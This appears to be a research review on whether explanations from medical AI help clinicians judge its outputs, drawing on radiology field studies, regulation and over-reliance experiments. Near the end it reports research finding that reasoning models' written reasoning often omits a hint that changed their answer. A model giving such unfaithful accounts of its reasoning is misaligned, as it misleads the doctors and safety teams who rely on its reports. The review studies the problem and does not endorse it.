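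The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The tool often marked harmless tissue that they had already considered, and they couldn't find out why it had marked one fleck of calcium and not another that looked identical. They also couldn't rely on the absence of a mark. One radiologist explained that if she thought a spot looked dangerous, she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked it.

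In the children's department, radiologists measured bone age in whole years, so they couldn't defend an answer from the tool as precise as 11 years and 8 months. One said she would have no answer if someone asked how she knew. In another case, she judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, but the tool put it close to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the textbook to find out why, saw nothing new and kept her answer. The algorithm's published documentation described heat maps that would have shown which bones mattered most, but the hospital hadn't installed them.

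Lebovitz and colleagues ruled out some obvious explanations for the difference. All three departments had positive attitudes to AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool could reduce the radiologists' doubt, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. The cases fit this explanation well. Chest radiologists mainly feared missing a nodule, and a circle on the scan showed them exactly where to look. For breast radiologists, the hardest question was whether a spot they had already seen was malignant, and a mark on the spot didn't help them answer it. The bone age radiologists had only one image to re-examine.

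The chest radiologists never learned the tool's reasons either. They looked for their own reasons in the scan. So people can use an unexplained output well if it is specific and they have the time and evidence to check it. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation" and stress that it isn't a substitute for explanations. They also warn that experts who can't examine how a tool reached its answer lose a chance to improve their own judgement.

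The study covered only three departments in one hospital, so it can't show which of the differences between them mattered most. The researchers also didn't know how patients fared in the long run, so it is unclear whether the breast radiologists were right to ignore a tool that marked so much harmless tissue. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of a spot the tool hadn't marked. A week later a colleague judged the spot benign, which agreed with the tool, but nobody could confirm that judgment. The radiologists might also have given more attention to a more accurate mammography tool than the one from 2019.

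### Whether tested accuracy is enough

One leader of AI research at the hospital told Lebovitz and colleagues that users didn't need explanations as long as they could see that a tool performed well. This was wrong about how radiologists behaved in two of the three departments. Published studies had found that the lung and breast tools detected cancer about as well as radiologists, and that the bone age tool matched specialists' judgements of normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases, though a tool can match those judgements and still often disagree about the exact age. The radiologists who refused to rely on this record were not necessarily right to do so.

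According to Cinà and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues (2021) argued that doctors do not need explanations from a proven AI system, because medicine already uses interventions that nobody fully understands. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

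Doctors have also made mistakes by following convincing reasons. For many years surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. If medical theories are this unreliable, a doctor who prefers a less accurate system because its reasons sound sensible may harm patients. On this view, hospitals should test each system for a particular task and use it only for that task.

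The blood-pressure warning system that Wijnberge and colleagues tested supports this argument. It worked in their trial, although Abgrall and colleagues point out that its output has no straightforward physiological explanation.

Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that a neural network predicting pneumonia deaths ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could see and correct.

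Supporters of explanations treat this as a clear success. Opponents reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. They are right, but a direct test would have meant sending some patients with asthma home and counting the deaths. Looking at the model's reasons revealed the problem without harming anyone. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial starts, so hospitals can use both explanations and testing.

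Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs. An AI system may be more like a radiography machine than a pill, and hospitals allow only specialists to operate those machines because users need to understand how they can fail. AI advice also differs from a drug such as lithium because a doctor has to combine the advice with her own opinion, and she can't learn how to do that from an average accuracy figure.

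### Whether current methods can explain one case

Existing methods may not supply good reasons, even if reasons would be useful. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) held that explanations can help people examine how a model works in general, but not judge whether a single output is right. Users often can't tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

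Abgrall and colleagues describe how DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and altered images to study models that detected COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. DeGrave's team found that some models relied on details such as the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. This was a valuable discovery about the models, but a doctor who sees one heat map with a bright patch over a lung can't tell whether the model detected an infection there or something else in the same place.

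In 2022 a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School compared seven heat map methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions on chest X-rays. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that every method did worse than the radiologists. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, Rajpurkar concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions. When a map misses the diseased area, the map may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the model used the wrong area, and a doctor with one patient can't tell which. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still describes explanation methods as unstable and of limited fidelity to the model.

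Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. A pixel means nothing on its own, so the doctor has to guess what pattern the model found in a highlighted area. A blood glucose level in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that it raised a patient's predicted risk can judge whether that makes sense. This answers the problem of interpretation well, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful to the model. The two explanation methods in the Australian interviews disagreed even though every input had a clear meaning.

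### The patient who may be the exception

The main reply to the argument from accuracy is that a doctor treats one patient at a time. Suppose a sepsis system is right for 92% of 950 ordinary patients but only half of 50 organ transplant patients. It is right in 899 of the 1,000 cases, or about 90%. A doctor who knows only that overall figure would trust the system's advice on a transplant patient far too much, because for those patients it is no better than a coin toss.

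An explanation might alert her. Drugs that protect a transplanted organ can suppress a fever, so she has cause to doubt a low score if the main reason given for it is a normal temperature. Amann and colleagues argue along similar lines that imperfect data will always produce some errors and that even careful validation is unlikely to remove every bias. They therefore distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one prediction, which can help a doctor spot a patient who differs from those in the system's training data.

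They also acknowledge that doctors rely on laboratory tests without the second kind of explanation. A laboratory can describe a test's chemistry but can't explain why one patient's result came out as it did. Someone who puts accuracy first could therefore argue that the doctor needs separate accuracy figures for transplant patients rather than an explanation. Where such figures exist, they are probably the better evidence. But no hospital can test every combination of age, illness and medication, so some patients will always fall outside the groups studied.

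The reply also assumes that doctors can recognise an exception from an explanation, which needs evidence about how well people decide with explanations. Blackman, who reviewed the published arguments on both sides, found a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This seems reasonable, because a doctor who receives unexplained advice can still examine the patient, as the chest radiologists examined the scan, but has no such opportunity when a system acts alone.

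### What the law requires

US law gives developers an incentive to provide reasons. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to describe, in plain language, the patients a product is for, the inputs it needs, how its algorithm works and the evidence behind it. The revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

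The exemption leaves out many of the systems that doctors find hardest to question. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however well its output is explained, so the exemption wouldn't cover any of the three radiology tools in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues. The FDA also excludes software for time-critical decisions, because the professional may not have time to review the basis of the advice. A system that warns of sepsis in an emergency department would probably be excluded for that reason. Hospitals can still use such products, but developers have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which don't include a general duty to explain each output.

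The European Union's AI Act deals separately with the person who uses a system and the person affected by it. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Abgrall and colleagues note that Article 13 doesn't specify how explainable a system must be.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems has a significant adverse effect on someone. That person has the right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right belongs to the patient or loan applicant, but whoever made the decision will need to know enough to answer. It covers systems listed in Annex III, including those used for credit scoring and emergency patient triage. It doesn't cover the many diagnostic tools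 that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and had an original start date of 2 August 2026. But it depends on the rules that define which listed systems are high-risk, so patients and applicants will probably get little practical use from it before December 2027.

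## When an explanation helps people judge an unfamiliar output

In many experiments, people decide better once they see an AI's answer, and adding an explanation changes little. In a typical three-group experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, adding if-then rules to a model's predictions had no detectable benefit. The predictions helped people judge incomes, where the model was right about 84% of the time. They made no significant difference to judgements about reoffending, where the model was right about 69% of the time and people without it were right 63.7% of the time.

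Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when the models were wrong. The rules didn't measurably improve that sense. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions scored higher than the model on the same cases. Ten of those 14 had judged reoffending without rules, and three had judged it with them.

Lay people guessing at incomes may know too little to use an explanation, but an explanation also added little for neurosurgeons, who knew far more about their task. *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, reports an experiment from 2021 and 2022 in which 35 neurosurgeons judged from MRI scans whether a brain tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade tumour. They judged each scan alone, again after seeing a neural network's answer,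 and a third time after also seeing a heat map meant to explain that answer. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the network's answer, and only to 88.5% with the heat map as well. The network scored 88.0% by itself.

| Surgeons' correct decisions | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
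| Where the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

(The percentages average over surgeons, six of whom stopped early, so they don't match these counts exactly.)

Seeing the AI's answer helped surgeons when it was right, but when it was wrong, it led them to abandon eight correct decisions. A useful explanation would have undone some of that harm. Adding the heat map increased the number of correct decisions in those cases by one. Surgeons changed only 13 of 759 decisions after seeing it, nine for the better and four for the worse.

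The surgeons' comments suggest that this was because the heat map showed where the network had found something important, but not what it had found. One surgeon wondered whether a coloured patch marked the dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, then noticed a larger area of dead tissue with no colour and concluded, "I don't know, it's just confusing." Surgeons were more likely to ask for an explanation when they disagreed with the network, which is when they most needed to know whether it was right.

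The order of events may also have affected the result. Surgeons always saw the heat map last, after answering twice, and people can be reluctant to change an answer they have just confirmed. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this reluctance from a failure of the heat map itself.

Other explanations have helped more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI's answer and 82.7% when they also saw explanations modelled on a dermatologist's reasoning. The score is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless spots. The gain was small and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Ud Din and colleagues also found in their review that explanations built from examples or medical concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and their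 decisions in several studies, while heat maps and similar displays more often improved only their opinions.

### A marked route and a list of weights

Fok and Weld explain these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than solving the case from scratch.

Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a route leads from the entrance to the exit, a person can either trust that answer or solve the maze, in which case they didn't need the AI. But if the AI also marks its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a route may mean exploring every dead end, but checking one takes only as long as following it. Many problems in computer science are like this. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points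 match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

A list of feature weights describes how a model reached its prediction, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is true. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and shows that three earlier offences raised the risk while his age lowered it. A judge can confirm the offences and the age, but will know no more than before about whether the defendant will reoffend. No explanation could fully verify the prediction, because two people with identical records can behave differently.

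The same kind of explanation can help people check an AI's output in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld compare two systems that highlight text. One answers a question about Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted reference work that says he was born in Ulm, so a reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. The other judges whether a film review is favourable and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which was the original task.

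An explanation can also let a person check an answer only partially. If a marked route crosses a wall, the person knows that route fails, but another might exist. To judge which of three exits is nearest, the person would need to see the shortest route to each, because a route to one of them proves very little.

Feature weights and heat maps sometimes expose an error. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and its heat map marks something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions overall. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. A model can also be right even though its explanation looks wrong, so a doctor who rejects its answer may be rejecting a correct one, and either way she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

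Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In their judgement, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and people and AI together beat either alone in all five. Among the other 24, the combination beat both in only three, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. The table fits their theory but doesn't really test it, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public.

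If the theory is right, even a poor system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, advised by an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always let her tell whether it is right. She accepts the 10% of answers that pass her check and does the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. The AI's errors don't lower her accuracy because she catches them all, but the gain is only two percentage points and might not be worth the time she spends checking.

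### The cost and benefit of checking

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only how hard the explanation is to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) did this in five maze experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the one that the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a marked route to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

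The first experiment used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. The marked route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in the two smaller sizes. People could solve the smallest mazes at a glance, so the route saved them almost no work. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route followed fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often.

In the second experiment, some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right...") beside the maze. The directions contained the same information as the marked line, but people had to trace them square by square. These participants over-relied more than those who saw the line, and about as much as those who saw no explanation.

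The third experiment made errors easy to see by turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, which suggests that people readily reject errors they can see. However, the group was very small, and a real system couldn't offer this display, because a system that could detect where its reasoning had failed could correct its answer.

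Motivation also mattered. In the fourth experiment, over-reliance fell when the reward for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50 cents.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning 50 for doing it with an explanation. The offer for the explanation option fell each time they picked it and rose each time they turned it down, so after five choices it was near the amount at which they had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a marked route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a marked route than for written directions. They valued explanations most in the conditions where explanations tended to reduce over-reliance.

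Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on AI partly because they choose not to spend effort checking it, and that designers can influence this choice. They suggest that explanations failed in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. However, their own explanations made errors unusually easy to catch, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. The participants were also crowd workers solving a puzzle that some of them enjoyed, so the results are weak evidence of how often a tired doctor would check an explanation.

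Invented figures make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a diagnostic system errs in 15% of cases, a doctor's check catches 60% of those errors, and averting an error is worth 100 points. An average check is then worth:

0.15 × 0.60 × 100 = 9 points

If checking means rereading the whole chart, which deducts 12 points, the doctor will reasonably skip it. If the system points to two lab results that she can look up for a deduction of 4 points, she will check and come out 5 points ahead. The explanation makes the check easy enough to be worth doing, without making the system more accurate or the doctor better at spotting errors.

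Whether the check is worth doing can depend on who is deciding. The doctor spends her own time on it, while the patient bears most of the harm from an error. If the doctor values an averted error at only 40 points, the check is worth 3.6 points to her, so she will skip it even if she values the time it takes at only 4 points.

Checking each output is also less worthwhile when the system is more accurate. If the error rate falls from 15% to 3%, the check is worth only 1.8 points. A doctor who stops checking at that stage may be acting reasonably, but will miss the system's remaining errors. Looking for them would be worthwhile only if the check took much less effort or the stakes were much higher.

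So far the example assumes that checking never does harm. In practice, a doctor who looks for problems will sometimes find one that isn't there and overturn a right answer. The system is right in 85% of cases, so even a low rate of false alarms is expensive. If wrongly overturning an answer costs 100 points, the sums change as follows:

| Share of right answers that the check overturns | Loss from overturned answers | Value of the check | Net value at a cost of 4 |
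|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 5% | 4.25 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

Above about 10.6%, the check does more harm than good, even if it takes no time or money. For the system that errs in 3% of cases, the limit is just under 2%. So as a system improves, the person checking it needs to be more careful about overruling it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a person's accuracy depends on which AI recommendations they reject. In its experiment, the AI gave the right advice on eight of 12 loan applications. Someone who rejected four recommendations could in theory get all 12 decisions right, if those four were the AI's errors. Someone who rejected four correct recommendations would get only four decisions right. Both people would be equally sceptical, so an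 explanation that only makes people more suspicious could lead to either score.

### GPT-4's reasoning and 101 radiologists

A written argument for a diagnosis gives a doctor more to check than a heat map does, because she can compare its claims with the scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this helps. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and gave each 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a few lines about the patient and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists had to type in a diagnosis, with no options to choose from.

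Three of the four groups also saw output from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 24 | | |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
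| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning behind a diagnosis scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from negligible to about twice the estimate.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists judge whether it was right. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted it in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw the diagnosis alone. (The ranges depend on whether the accompanying text was also correct.) When the diagnosis was wrong, those who saw the reasoning still adopted it in 30% of cases, about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone (25% to 31%). Compared with the diagnosis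 alone, then, the reasoning seems to have reduced under-reliance, but there is no sign that it reduced over-reliance. Only radiologists given the ranked list did clearly worse with wrong advice, adopting a wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, so it was right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. Radiologists in that group therefore had better advice as well as more explanation. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

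The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained significant. Second, they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was no longer significant. Spitzer and colleagues object that the second analysis excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. That is fair, and a real advantage is also harder to detect with fewer cases. Still, the experiment supports asking GPT-4 to reason step by step more strongly than it supports the claim that reading the reasoning improves a doctor's judgement.

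GPT-4 working alone also scored higher than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists could have raised their scores by accepting more of its advice without checking it. Newer models make different and probably fewer mistakes than GPT-4, so the result may not apply to them.

The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so if the hospital had let them choose on that basis, they would have had no reason to pick the one associated with the best diagnoses.

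### Answers outside a person's own knowledge

Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question because they don't know the answer has much less to check an AI's explanation against than a radiologist with a scan in front of her. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using 308 US adults and 12 yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

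Participants saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers in the summer of 2024 using ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, and half of them were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both, and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
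|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without explanations or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, presumably because the true answers to these questions tend to sound false. Explanations alone made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources alone helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. With both, people accepted right answers most often, but they followed wrong ones almost as often as they did without any help. The overall accuracy figures are less informative, because few people would use a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

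Sources can supply knowledge a person lacks, but only if the person reads them. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. When the answer was wrong and had no explanation, they spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question with sources and 0.89 minutes without them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. Others said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

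The links in this experiment were also better than many that chatbots supply. All were real and relevant, and most of their information seemed accurate, even when the answer above them was wrong. Fake or irrelevant links would make an answer look just as credible but give the reader no way to discover the error.

Explanations sometimes let people catch an error without outside knowledge. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when they had no explanation.

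A contradiction in an explanation is a useful but unreliable sign of a wrong answer. The other nine wrong answers had consistent explanations, as did all the right answers, so consistency was weak evidence that an answer was right. The researchers also didn't plant the contradictions, and the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most readers could miss a contradiction in a long or technical answer. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their remaining errors will be harder to catch this way.

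Experts face a harder version of the problem when a system's output goes beyond what anyone in their field knows. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself without human teaching and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal representations for ideas new to human chess that people could still learn. They taught these ideas to four grandmasters, using positions chosen to illustrate them. According to an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), all four improved at solving such positions.

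This kind of explanation adds to what the expert knows rather than defending one output, so she may be able to judge later outputs that would otherwise have looked like mistakes. Chess suits this approach because a grandmaster can play through the moves that follow a strange idea and see why it works. A doctor who learns an unfamiliar warning sign from a model may wait months to find out whether it is reliable, and the patients will differ in many other ways. Four of the world's best players are also a very small sample, and improvement on chosen positions doesn't show that they could recognise the same ideas in a game.

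### Checking an answer and diagnosing a system

An explanation can help someone check a single output even if it isn't faithful to how the AI reached that output. Kim and colleagues picked each answer themselves, right or wrong, and asked ChatGPT why it was correct. ChatGPT was justifying answers it hadn't reached itself, but readers could still use contradictions in its explanations to reject wrong answers.

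Fok and Weld point out that people do something similar when they solve a problem by intuition and work out the argument afterwards. Another person can still check whether the argument holds, even though the first person didn't use it to find the answer. Conversely, a faithful explanation can be useless for checking. The full list of weights in a large statistical model shows exactly how it made a prediction, but nobody could verify the prediction by reading the list. The neurosurgeons had a milder version of this problem. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 ways of making heat maps and chosen the one most faithful to the network, but the surgeons still couldn't tell what the coloured areas meant.

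But an answer can be wrong even when the reasons given for it are true. Suppose a language model's output gives sepsis as the probable diagnosis for a confused woman in the emergency department because her lactate and temperature are both raised. The doctor confirms both findings in her chart. But the woman had a seizure shortly before she arrived, which can also raise both, so the diagnosis may still be wrong. An explanation that leaves out the seizure doesn't remind the doctor of it. True reasons in medicine usually make an answer more likely without proving it, unlike a valid route through a maze, which proves that the answer is right.

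A hospital that wants to know how a system works needs faithful explanations. Suppose a sepsis model relies heavily on whether a doctor has already ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, but its written explanations mention only lactate and blood pressure. A doctor can still check those measurements and treat the patient. But managers who read the explanations would think the system can warn staff about patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, when it mostly flags patients whom a doctor already suspected. Checking the measurements for one patient after another would never reveal this. Caruana's team discovered the misleading pattern about asthma and pneumonia only because they could see what their model had learned from the data.

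For language models, the written reasoning often fails this test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most cases, then, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it.

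These percentages show that a model can produce detailed reasoning that omits a decisive influence on its answer. They aren't a good estimate of how often a current medical system would do this, because both models are well out of date and a planted hint is an unusual kind of influence. Such an omission matters little to a doctor who uses the reasoning as a list of things to check in the chart, but it could badly mislead a safety team that uses it to predict how the system will behave with other patients.

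## When an explanation makes a wrong output more convincing

An explanation causes over-reliance if people follow wrong advice more often with the explanation than without it. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people slightly more likely to follow wrong answers. Other experiments have found larger effects or none, depending partly on how much participants already knew.

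Suppose a system attributes the 70-year-old woman's fever and confusion to a urinary infection when she has meningitis. Its explanation lists the white blood cells in her urine, her fever, and the fact that infections often confuse older people. All of this is true, but many older women have white cells in their urine without being ill. A busy doctor may find the explanation complete enough that she doesn't check whether the woman's neck is stiff. If the screen had shown only "urinary infection", the doctor would have had to work out the reasons herself and might have noticed how weak they were.

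A fluent explanation can make readers feel that they understand a conclusion. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that written explanations persuade people more than other kinds because they leave the reader so little to work out. Readers have to interpret the coloured patches on a heat map or compare similar cases themselves, whereas a written explanation already connects the features to the conclusion. A doctor can follow every step of it without noticing that it leaves something out.

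Explanations also direct attention to features that fit the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that someone who reads that a mole has an "irregular border" may then see a slightly uneven edge as irregular. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, an AI judged whether reviews were favourable and highlighted the words that supported its answer. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights, roughly three in ten said they used them to read faster. Anyone who skims this way will mostly see evidence for the AI's answer.

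People may also take a well-written explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite research showing that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious, and an AI's wrong answer may give them no reason for suspicion. In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI making errors while appearing very certain. One consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes are usually detectable because the doctor has skipped part of the examination or sounds unsure. An AI's mistake may come without either clue, and the surgeon feared that junior doctors wouldn't feel able to question it.

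These accounts are plausible, but most experiments measure only what people decide, so they can't show which of the processes was at work.

### Reviews and logic questions

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate, so that nobody could do very well by copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and on 13 of the 20 logic questions.

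Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. The researcher shortened a test-preparation book's explanations for the correct options and made up supporting arguments of the same length and tone for the incorrect ones. When the AI got a logic question wrong, the participants who saw explanations read a competent argument for the wrong answer.

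Seeing the AI's answer and confidence helped people in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw them scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without AI. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference to overall scores in any task, and on beer reviews people who saw one scored 88%. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the overall scores.

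The AI's confidence figure was also hard to improve on as a guide to its errors. When the researchers split each set of reviews at the AI's median confidence, seven of its eight errors fell among the 25 reviews with lower confidence. A participant who took more care with those reviews would have given almost every error a closer look.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did about five points better than people who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot. After every review, participants learned whether they had answered correctly, so they soon found out that the AI made obvious mistakes. Among those whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI on book reviews, compared with 11% on the logic questions.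 Doctors seldom get such quick feedback, so they would probably take much longer to become suspicious.

For beer reviews, 53% of participants found the explanations useful when a person had picked out the supporting phrases, compared with 38% when software had done so, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Bansal and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for explanations that show people when the AI might be wrong, rather than the most convincing ones.

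The participants were crowd workers who had never done the task before, and the AI's mistakes cost them a few cents. The results are good evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance even when people are paid to avoid it, but they don't show how professionals would react.

### A biased model and its heat maps

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians using a model whose explanations should have exposed its flaws. Their online vignette study ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term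 lung damage, often from smoking) was a cause.

The clinicians decided the first two cases alone and were right in 73% of their judgements. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

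| Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

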